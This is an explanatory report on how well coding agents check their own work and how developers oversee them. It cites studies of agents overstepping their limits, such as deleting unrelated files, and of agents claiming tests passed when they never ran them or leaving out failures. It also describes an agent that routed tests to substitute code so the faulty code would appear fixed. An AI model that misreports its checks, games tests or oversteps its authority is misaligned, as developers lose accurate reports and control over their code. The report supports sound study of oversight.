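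The user's wording can add to the waste. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026), of the company PointFive, varied only the instruction across 24 coding tasks. When the instruction demanded unusual certainty, agents typically made 1.75 more tool calls after the code already worked, but did not succeed more often. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times.

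In the same study, runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none. That ratio probably overstates how much the checks add to the cost, because the researchers didn't assign redundant checking at random and the choice of harness alone changed costs by a factor of 5 to 30.

Telling an agent to check less can also go wrong. Weinberger and Hozez tested an instruction that set the scope, asked for the smallest sufficient change and said when to stop. On clear tasks it did no measurable harm. On an ambiguous task, three of five runs with the instruction failed hidden tests, compared with none of five without it. The failures occurred because the agents hadn't read a requirements file in the project. Five runs is a small sample, but the shop could easily have the same problem. If a document in its project specifies which midnight ends an offer, an agent told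 to stop early might never open it.

It therefore seems safer to limit repetition than to limit investigation. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gives sample rules for this, such as running each validation only once for a given state of the code. OpenAI's similar wording for GPT-6 has the model complete the required checks, then broaden or repeat them only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it.

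Anthropic's sample wording for Opus 5 tells the model not to use subagents to check its own work. But its general guide to Claude Code recommends a review by a new subagent before the user treats a task as done, especially after long unattended work. A developer could follow both by forbidding these reviews for ordinary tasks and requesting them for long or risky changes. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, which can lead to unnecessary code and tests for impossible cases. It recommends telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

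### Scope expansion

Excess checks usually don't change the project. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the first excess command changed no files in at least 89% of the runs that had one. But scope expansion, in which an agent adds steps the user didn't request, can change what the user receives.

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can do this and may also use its own judgment about what the task should be. For narrow tasks, it suggests telling the model to deliver what was asked, mention any better approach in one sentence, and ask only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. If the shop's agent found a rounding error in refunds while testing discount codes, these instructions would direct it to report the error without changing the refund code.

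Some unrequested work is unavoidable. For example, an agent adding discount codes needs somewhere to store their expiry dates, even if the request never mentions a database. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore separate necessary side changes from scope expansion. They treat an expansion more leniently if the agent asked first or, for reversible actions only, if it disclosed the change and explained how to undo it.

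A user can greatly reduce the risk that an agent oversteps by briefly stating in the prompt what it is authorized to do. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks in which they could overstep, for example by deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included such a statement, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without one. The researchers treat this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that reads its limits in the prompt no longer has to infer them.

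In *SNARE* (2026), agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but the scenarios were designed to elicit such behavior, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. Users' wording can also lead agents to make larger code changes. Of the kinds of wording that Weinberger and Hozez tried, only language that broadened the task did so consistently.

### A discount code and a typo

The line in the shop's AGENTS.md, "Run all tests before finishing," suits neither a new discount feature nor a spelling correction.

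Suppose the checkout page displays "Your code has expried." Anthropic advises users to request a fix this small directly, without a plan. The main risk is that a test or another part of the program depends on the misspelt text. The agent can search the project for that text and run any test that contains it. Under the standing rule, the agent runs every test in the project to correct one word, and a Stop hook would force the full run even if the model could identify it as unnecessary.

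The same rule is too weak for the discount codes, because the existing tests don't involve expiry dates and can all pass while the new feature is wrong. The developer would do better to include the owner's decision about midnight in the request, ask for tests of guest orders and of payments that cross midnight, and rule out changes to refunds. A completion condition could require the new tests to pass with the existing test files unchanged, and a Stop hook could run the whole checkout suite.

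Even then, every visible test might use the shop's website. The agent could add the expiry rule only to the website's checkout page, which would still let customers use expired codes in the shop's phone app. The developer could catch this with a withheld test that places an order through the app. Another withheld test could cover the night when the clocks change.

The line in AGENTS.md could instead distinguish wording changes from changes to prices or payments, but the agent would have to classify each task correctly. A hook could choose the tests based on which files changed, but the error message and the payment code may be in the same file. The developer might therefore let the agent choose its checks while it works and have a server run the full suite once, before anyone merges the change.

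## How much does an agent's own checking prove?

A coding agent's report that all tests pass is fairly good evidence that the code runs and does what the agent took the request to mean, but much weaker evidence that the code is right. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that ten recent models completed 95% of programming requests on average when given one request at a time. When they chained 20 requests and left the agents to check their own work, the agents completed only 51% of the chains.

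An agent's checking can fail in two ways. The check may miss the error, for instance because the test expects the same wrong answer that the code gives. Or the agent may misreport the check, by claiming a test run that never happened or by leaving out a failure. A developer can catch a false report by comparing it with the session log. This comparison won't expose a test that expects the wrong answer, because the test did pass.

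### When the code and its tests share a mistake

The developer of the online shop asked for discount codes that expire at midnight in the customer's time zone. Suppose the agent compares the expiry date with the "local" time. The checkout code runs on the shop's server, where "local" time is UTC, and not on the customer's laptop, where it would be the customer's time. The agent has in effect read "midnight" as midnight on the server.

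The agent then writes two tests for a code that is valid until the end of 31 March. One sets the clock to 23:59 that day and checks that the checkout accepts the code. The other sets it to 00:01 on 1 April and checks that the checkout refuses it. Both tests pass because they use the server's clock, as the checkout does. They look careful because they cover the minutes on either side of midnight.

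| Order | What the shop wanted | Time on the server | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 20:00 on 31 March | Accept | 03:00 on 1 April | Refuses |
| Auckland, 09:00 on 1 April | Refuse | 20:00 on 31 March | Accepts |

Customers in Los Angeles lose the discount seven hours early, and customers in Auckland keep it 13 hours too long. This is a silent defect, an error that no visible test, crash or warning reveals.

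More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the agent would derive every expected answer from the same misreading. To expose the mistake, a test needs an input for which the two readings give different results, such as an evening order from Los Angeles, and an expected answer based on the correct reading.

To illustrate how much the source of the tests matters, suppose that the code writer and the test writer each misread 5% of requests. If they are two people whose misreadings are unrelated, both will misread 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of requests, or one in 400. If one agent writes the code and the tests from a single reading, both can be wrong on as many as 5% of requests, or one in 20.

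Cuadron and Gupta measured how often model-written tests match what developers wanted. Four models wrote test suites from a description of a change, and the researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct code. The correct code passed only 30% of GPT-5.6's suites and 56% of Fable 5's, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in between. An agent that kept editing the correct code until it passed one of the other suites would have made the code wrong.

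These percentages probably exaggerate how often the models misunderstood a request. One faulty test is enough to make correct code fail a whole suite. Some of the descriptions may also have been ambiguous, in which case the model's tests and the developers' code could both be reasonable.

A test can also pass because it runs code other than what the user will receive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents repair tasks in deliberately broken environments. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in files it wasn't allowed to edit. After dozens of steps, it put a replacement for the faulty code into a test configuration file. The tests would then have run the replacement while the faulty code stayed in the project. The researchers detected this kind of substitution in only ten of more than 17,000 runs with a fault in the environment.

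### Twenty requests in a row

A silent defect does more harm when later work depends on it. After the discount codes, the shop might ask for a reminder email on the last day of an offer. An agent in a new session would find an expiry function with passing tests and probably reuse it. The reminder would then give customers in Los Angeles the wrong deadline, even though the agent had made no new mistake about time zones.

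Cuadron and Gupta, both of Amazon, built a benchmark to measure this effect. They assembled 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for a change that the project's developers once made. A language model wrote the requests from the developers' tests, without seeing their code. A typical request is about 490 words long, so the agents had far more detailed instructions than the shop's single sentence.

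Every request began in a fresh conversation, on the project as the previous request had left it. The agent could read and edit files, run code and write its own tests, and it submitted the work when it believed it had finished. The researchers then ran hidden tests for the new request and all earlier ones. They didn't tell the agent the result, and they moved on to the next request whether the work was right or wrong. Each model attempted each chain eight times.

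| Model | Chains that passed every hidden test at the end | Chains with no failure at any step | Single requests completed within chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% |
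| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% |

Success rates are lower for chains than for single requests partly because an agent must complete every request in a chain. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each request, independent of the others. Its chance of completing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it would probably fail at least one request in a month of work that nobody else checks.

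The requests in the experiment weren't independent. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models, and another 16% were completed by none. If failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. The middle column of the table matches the illustration most closely and averages about 39%. The left column is higher because it counts a chain as complete if the agent had repaired every earlier failure by request 20, even by accident.

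Agents completed only 66% to 84% of single requests within the chains, compared with 95% when they were given requests one at a time, and arithmetic doesn't explain this gap. One possible reason is that agents write code that is hard to build on. To test this, the researchers gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by its developers and one by the agent, after both had passed all the hidden tests. Success rates on the two differed by less than four percentage points for every model.

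Undetected mistakes made much more difference. When an agent had to build on code that had failed hidden tests, it failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when it attempted the same request on the developers' code. Agents also completed fewer requests as mistakes accumulated. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but 61.1% when three or more were. GLM-5.3 fell from 93.2% to 82.9%. Some of this decline may reflect project difficulty, since agents leave more failures in harder projects.

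Most mistakes also stayed in the project. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed at some point. In the shop, the reminder email gives an agent no reason to reconsider which midnight the developer meant.

For every model but one, the most common failure was breaking something the request hadn't mentioned. In 23% to 43% of attempts, the agent's changes for a later request broke a test that had passed before, usually one for its own earlier work. Agents also left out parts of the request, implemented the wrong logic, or wrote code that the program never reached. A language model sorted the failures into these groups and nobody checked its labels, so the ranking is tentative.

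An agent can miss that it has broken an existing feature even if its tests for the new one are excellent. In the shop, the agent might test discount codes thoroughly and never notice that refunds now return the undiscounted price. The project's full test suite would catch this if it covers refunds. The agents in the benchmark couldn't rely on that, because the researchers kept the developers' new tests for each request hidden, even during later requests.

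That makes the benchmark harsher than projects in which each feature arrives with tests written by people. The benchmark also has other limits. Its projects are mostly small, with a median of about 420 lines of code, and all are in Python. For one in five requests, two models had failed in all 16 attempts to implement the written description, so some descriptions may have been inadequate. However, agents completed these requests only slightly less often than the others, so they can't explain much of the gap.

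The researchers also tried four of the models in three other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, and no model completed more chains. They didn't try Claude Code or a harness that stops the agent from finishing while tests fail.

### Asking a model to look again

If an agent's own tests miss an error, a second look at the finished code might still find it. Anthropic recommends having a new subagent review long unattended work. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether models can find errors in finished code. They paired wrong implementations from their chains with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, without knowing which model had written them. The models could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

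On average, the models judged correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven accepted nearly everything, including 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

The researchers summarize this with Youden's J, which is the share of wrong code rejected plus the share of correct code accepted, minus 1. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one who accepts everything or decides at random scores 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.15, rejecting 23% of the wrong code and accepting 92% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.01.

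The same figures can be used to work out how much an approval should reassure a developer. Let w be the share of submissions that are wrong, a the share of wrong submissions that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of correct ones that it accepts. The chance that an accepted submission is wrong is

w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b).

Suppose 5% of submissions are wrong. Approval by Opus 5.5 lowers the chance of an error to 4.2%. Approval by GPT-6 Astra lowers it to 4.9%, and GPT-6 Astra also rejects more than half of all correct work. A hypothetical check that accepted 10% of wrong code and 95% of correct code would lower the chance to about 0.6%.

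The reviewing models' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but they rarely distinguished correct implementations from wrong ones. Even the best model, Opus 5.5, wrote tests that passed the correct implementation and failed the wrong one in only 13% of pairs. The reviewer worked from the same written request as the code's author, so it could misread the request in the same way or overlook the same requirement.

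A model also tends to accept more of its own wrong code than of other models', even when the code isn't labeled with its name. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. A developer who wants a second model's opinion therefore has some reason to choose one from a different company, although no pairing in this experiment checked code reliably.

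The experiment is a hard test of review because every wrong implementation had already passed its author's own checks, so the obvious errors were gone. It also scored only the final verdict. A reviewer that wrongly accepts the discount codes but adds "this uses the server's clock" gets no credit for giving the shop's developer the one fact needed.

### When the report is wrong

So far, the agent has told the truth about its checks, but an agent can also oversell its work by reporting it as more complete or better checked than the session record shows. The shop's agent might report that all tests pass when it never ran them, or mention the 40 tests that passed and leave out the two that failed. It might also say that the announcement email looks right on a phone when it had no way to display the email. A report can count as overselling even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone.

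*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of their commands. Parikh tested 14 setups: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and 11 models running in a harness called OpenCode. He gave each agent a small project and a one-line instruction. Each setup went through six scenarios three times, for 18 runs per setup.

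Parikh counted a run as faulty if the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI had five faulty runs out of 18 and Claude Code had two, while most setups had none. Parikh doesn't break these totals down by fault, so we can't tell how many of the runs included a false claim about tests.

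Eighteen runs are also too few to show that a fault never happens. A setup that misreported 15% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 without a misreport. For the same reason, the difference between two faulty runs and none isn't a sound basis for choosing a product.

In some of the same scenarios, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code did so in none. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI but in all six in OpenCode, which suggests that the harness can affect how candid an agent is. If the shop's documentation said that offers end at midnight in the customer's time zone but the developer insisted on midnight in London, a silent agent would hide a conflict that the developer needs to resolve.

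Parikh's method detects when an agent claims success without running any tests, but not when it claims success based on tests it ran before changing the code. Suppose the shop's agent runs every test successfully, then tidies up the expiry function and reports that all tests pass. The log contains a successful test run, but of an earlier version of the code.

Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard. In their experiment, an agent finished by stating whether it had verified its work and, if not, why not. They counted a claim of verification as supported only if relevant code had run successfully in the real project, on the version the agent delivered.

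Agents claimed to have verified their work in 5,674 runs. The researchers found that the record supported 37 of these claims and contradicted 17. They hadn't audited or couldn't resolve the other 5,620. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% (17 / 5,674), if all the remaining claims were true, to 99.35% ((17 + 5,620) / 5,674), if all of them were false. The researchers report this range and warn that their audit can't establish how often agents make false claims.

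Of the 54 settled claims, 17 (31%) were contradicted, but the researchers don't present those 54 as a random sample, so that rate may not hold for the other claims. They had also altered the environments used in about nine in ten of the runs, for example by removing access to test files, so even a complete audit wouldn't give a rate for everyday work.

Such environments put pressure on an agent's honesty because it may be unable to run the usual checks. When the project's test files were unreadable, agents said at the end that their work was unverified in only 12% of runs. In the other 88%, some agents ran out of steps before finishing, and others may have written their own tests and reported those as verification, so these runs did not all end with a false claim. A developer who reads "verified" would want to know which tests the agent meant.

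An accurate report can also omit what the agent has checked. In part of the same experiment, agents could hand a blocked task to a person by filing a ticket. A language model rated 3,149 of these tickets. Almost all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, which covered both what it had finished and what it had verified. Whoever took over the task would have had to work out the missing details from the project or the log.

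Looking for false reports is at least inexpensive. Parikh made his comparison with simple counts and fixed lists of phrases, and running the scenarios cost about two dollars per setup. A harness could do something similar after every session by adding the test commands, their results and the time of the last code edit to the agent's report. That would expose the claim about tests that never ran and the one about an earlier version, but not the mistake about midnight.

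### Is an imperfect check still better than none?

Even a weak check catches some errors, so an agent that tests its work is probably better than one that doesn't. During a session, an agent often runs the code, sees an error message and fixes the cause before the user sees anything. Studies that examine only submitted work can't count the errors fixed this way.

None of the experiments in this section measures how many errors agents catch by running code. That would require comparing agents that can run code with agents that can't, on the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta let their agents run code throughout, so their finding that agents' own tests "barely lower the chance of a miss" is about the errors that remain at submission. The finding doesn't justify stopping agents from testing, though it is a reason not to treat their tests as proof.

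Running tests also helps more when someone other than the agent has decided the expected answers, as the 222-test experiment in the previous section showed. Cuadron and Gupta found a smaller benefit when they left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project. With those tests, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the next requests. Some of that gain came from names and conventions in the tests that hinted at what the next request would need, rather than from better checking.

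An independent check helps even if the agent learns only that its work failed. In another part of their study, the researchers told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, but not what was wrong, and gave it one chance to repair the work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, and for three of the ten it was small enough to be due to chance.

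The message also made agents much more likely to repair a newly broken test before moving on.

| Model | Newly failing tests repaired without a message | Repaired after one message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.0% | 37.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.2% | 36.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 16.2% | 48.8% |
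| GLM-5.3 | 15.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9% | 28.0% |

These agents could often fix an error once they knew it existed. Starting afresh on the same code without being told about the error didn't help, so the benefit came from the information rather than the second attempt. After repairing a mistake, an agent failed the next request no more often than it did on code that had been right from the start.

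The outside check had drawbacks too. An agent told only that something is wrong may change working code, and the share of chains in which a passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The repairs also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

Telling the agent what was wrong worked better than telling it only that the repair had failed. When the researchers kept rejecting failed repairs by GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 without explanation, the share of mistakes repaired rose from about 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of unexplained rejection. For the shop, a message saying "a customer in Los Angeles couldn't use the code at 8 p.m." would help more than several saying that discount codes still don't work.

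An imperfect outside check can still be useful. When a simulated checker rejected correct work, the agent's unnecessary repair left the work passing about 98% of the time. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the check's benefit.

The researchers didn't simulate a checker who overlooks errors, which is the more likely weakness in practice. The message in the main experiment came from hidden tests that detected every failure the benchmark could measure. A developer who only tries the checkout page after each request will miss some failures, and how often people notice such errors is a separate question. But the developer can describe a problem in detail, and the researchers' message lacked that detail.

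A check's independence depends on where the expected answer comes from, so a check can be independent even if the agent runs it. The shop's owner could supply the expected results for the two orders from the start of this section: accept the code in Los Angeles at 20:00 on 31 March, and refuse it in Auckland at 09:00 on 1 April. The agent can turn these into tests and run them after every change. Its original implementation would fail both, so the agent would learn that "local" was the wrong clock before building the reminder email on it.

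## What do users still check themselves?

Users still mostly decide what the software must do and whether to accept it, and they leave much of the testing to the agent. While the agent works, many experienced users no longer approve every action but step in when they notice a problem.

The evidence comes from session records and surveys. Session records contain what users type and approve, but not checks made outside the session, such as reading the changed lines in another program or trying a discount code on a phone. Surveys can cover those checks, but they depend on developers' memory and honesty.

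### From approving actions to interrupting them

Much of the evidence on experienced users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its own products. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

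Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

People who give the agent more freedom also stop it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. A new user at the online shop would rarely need to interrupt, because they could refuse a change to the orders table when the permission prompt appeared. An experienced user might let the agent run, follow its output, and stop it if they noticed that it had misidentified the table that holds the discount codes.

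Other factors could partly explain both increases. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that everyone starts with manual approval switched on, so part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people adjusting the setting to suit them. If auto-approve leads to longer turns, users also have more chances to interrupt each turn.

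The mix of users also changes along the curve. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start, while people who disliked it may have left after a few sessions. The curves therefore don't show how much any one person's habits changed.

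The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the result less favorably, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but the increase was only four percentage points, and experienced users still let about ten of every eleven turns run without interruption. The records don't show whether users were watching those uninterrupted turns.

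Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, they wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing manually, deploying or committing the code. Users can also wait for the agent to finish and then test without interrupting it, so the 7% doesn't measure how common manual testing is.

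The agent also stops on its own to ask the user questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic classified, it offered a choice between approaches. In another 21%, it asked for diagnostic information or test results, presumably because the user could run something that the agent couldn't. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

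Among Anthropic's employees, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The customers' interruption rate rose, but the two measures aren't directly comparable because the employee figure is interventions per session, the customer figure is interruptions per turn, and Anthropic's employees aren't typical customers.

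### Who decides what counts as done

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

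The classifier has no separate category for checking. Suppose the shop's developer says that a discount code must still work in Los Angeles at 8 p.m. on the last day. This requirement helps define what counts as done, so the classifier should record it as a planning decision by the user. If Claude then chooses which tests to run, it makes an execution decision. If the developer reads the changed lines before committing them, the transcript may contain no decision.

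The percentages are therefore evidence that users usually set the goal, but they don't show who found out whether the code met it. They also appear to weight every decision equally, so choosing which midnight ends an offer would count the same as choosing which file to edit.

Users who leave the planning to the agent also prompt it less often. Claude took about 16 actions after each prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

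The study's rating of users' expertise includes how they check work. Its classifier rated users on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Sessions by users rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

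The link between asking for better checks and success may come partly from how expertise and success are measured, so it doesn't establish that better checks make sessions succeed. A user who asks for a sensible test can look more expert for asking, and the test can then supply the evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and dates, but that doesn't remove the overlap between the two measures.

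Anthropic says its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions and were consistent with automatic records, such as whether any code had changed. It didn't treat human labels as ground truth, because sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. The 70% and 20% figures are best read as rough proportions.

### What users ask for, and what they send back

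The records above belong to Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a public alternative, with almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 public projects, and data up to September 2026. The developers had installed a tool that logs agent sessions and agreed to publish the logs, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

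A language model labeled each prompt with one main purpose. The largest specific groups were understanding existing code (18.2%), version control tasks such as commits (12.6%), writing new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). Another 31.5% fell under "other". Refactoring, setting up connections and testing together made up the remaining 13.5% or so, which means testing was the main purpose of fewer than one prompt in seven.

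The low share suggests that users seldom send a prompt mainly to get something tested. It isn't the share of all prompts that asked for a check, though. "Add expiry dates and run the checkout tests" would probably count as writing new code, and "why does this order fail?" might count as debugging or understanding.

Users' replies after the agent has finished are better evidence of their own checking. For example, a developer who writes that the discount box covers the "pay" button has presumably looked at the page. Users corrected Claude Code's work, rejected it or reported a failure in 45.7% of their prompts, and they interrupted 4.5% of its turns.

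Pushback is an imperfect measure of checking. It includes complaints about style, and the most common type of user in the data was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects details without changing the goal. It also leaves out every check that found nothing wrong.

Users pushed back about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent had written, even in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. Such sessions rose from less than 20% of the total in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. People who write almost no code themselves therefore still look at some of the agent's output, even if it's only the running program.

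Users also decide what to keep. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into commits, mostly because users left the rest out. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, 65.0% survived. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean that the code fitted the request better or that users examined it less.

Frequent pushback doesn't guarantee safe code. The researchers ran Semgrep, which searches code for known security weaknesses, before and after each commit. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all of it. The projects and tasks may also have differed, so the gap isn't necessarily due to weaker checking alone.

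In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) measured developers' own checks separately from the checks they asked an agent to do. In March 2026, they recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The developers could run the project's 136 tests for these features at any time but couldn't read them. Afterwards, the developers explained their process and how their code worked.

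The five developers who explained the work best asked the agent for a check in 15.2% of their prompts, compared with 21.9% for the other five. Qiao and colleagues found that the groups that asked most often spent the least time running tests themselves. One developer passed 112 tests and asked for a check in 29.5% of prompts, but said afterwards, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests and asked in 6.5% of prompts, but explained the work well.

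These two people account for much of the difference. Without them, the averages are about 17% and 20%. People may be asking the agent to check instead of doing it themselves, but a study of ten developers is too small to establish that.

### What developers say they keep for themselves

In the surveys, developers divide the work much as Anthropic's records show, but they distinguish between kinds of checks. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) first analyzed writing and a recorded coding session by four well-known early adopters from 2025: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. They used this material to predict who the four would have wanted to do each task on a list. In August and September 2026, they asked other developers who *should* do these tasks.

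The table shows answers from 171 developers who used agents at least monthly. "Human" combines those who chose the human alone or mainly the human, and "agent" does the same for the agent.

| Task | Human | About equally | Agent | Prediction for the 2025 adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% | Human |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% | Human |
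| Implement and check with tests and linters | 15% | 19% | 66% | Agent |
| Review a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% | Shared |
| Split work into pieces that a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% | Human |
| Judge that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% | Human |

Developers separate running a test from deciding what it proves. Two-thirds of those surveyed would leave implementation and testing mainly to the agent, but almost three-quarters would decide for themselves what counts as evidence. The survey covered both implementation and testing in a single item, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly about who writes the code.

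Opinions on review are the most evenly divided. As many people lean towards the human as towards the agent, so the "shared" average includes many who would give the job mostly to one side.

The clearest change among these tasks is in who divides the work into reviewable pieces. The 2025 adopters did this themselves, while the 2026 respondents on average treat it as a shared task, and more of them favor the agent than the human. If the shop's agent delivers the database change, the checkout page and the refund logic as a single piece, the developer still has the final say, but the review is harder. The agent can therefore affect how well a person checks its work even when the person still does the checking.

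The 2025 evidence is the researchers' interpretation of what four prominent developers wrote, so comparing it with the 2026 responses doesn't measure a trend. The 2026 sample isn't representative either, since 63% of those who gave a country worked in Germany. German and other respondents answered similarly, though, which makes a large national bias less likely. The 69 respondents who didn't regularly use agents would keep more tasks for people, and only 21% of them would give implementation and testing mainly to the agent.

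Ververs and colleagues found that participants held humans accountable for agents' work in both years. All four early adopters considered themselves responsible for agent-written code. In the 2026 survey, users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers need to be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. The researchers asked about accountability only after the list of tasks, so that the question wouldn't push respondents towards assigning more tasks to humans.

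Accepting responsibility doesn't commit a developer to any particular amount of checking. For Willison, ownership means delivering code proven to work, while Hashimoto emphasizes a final human judgment before release. Steinberger looks after the overall design and verifies selectively. Two developers could both accept full responsibility for the discount codes, yet one might test an order from Los Angeles while the other only checks that the expiry rule is in a sensible part of the program.

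In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 agent users what they do in practice. Respondents could name more than one practice.

| What the check covers | Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Code | Inspect the changed lines | 56% |
| Code | Try to understand the approach behind the change | 53% |
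| Code | Rely on automated tests, including those a server runs | 38% |
| Code | Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Code | Rely on another AI tool | 12% |
| Actions | Require approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
| Actions | Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Actions | Require extra human review for high-risk changes | 50% |
| Actions | Log or audit what the agent does | 20% |

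Only 38% rely on automated tests, even though testing is one of the easiest checks to automate. One possible reason is that respondents don't consider tests the agent has already run to be part of their own review. Testing was also the activity for which they most often gave the agent high autonomy (53%), so some may leave the tests to the agent and spend their own time comparing the result with the requirements. Others may have few tests or may not trust them. The survey doesn't separate these cases.

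Reading code has become a bottleneck. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce, yet 52% said they carefully review most or all of it. At least 42 of the 203 respondents must have given both answers. They may review carefully and fall behind, or they may no longer think careful review means reading every line. Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written was very or extremely demanding for 59% of respondents.

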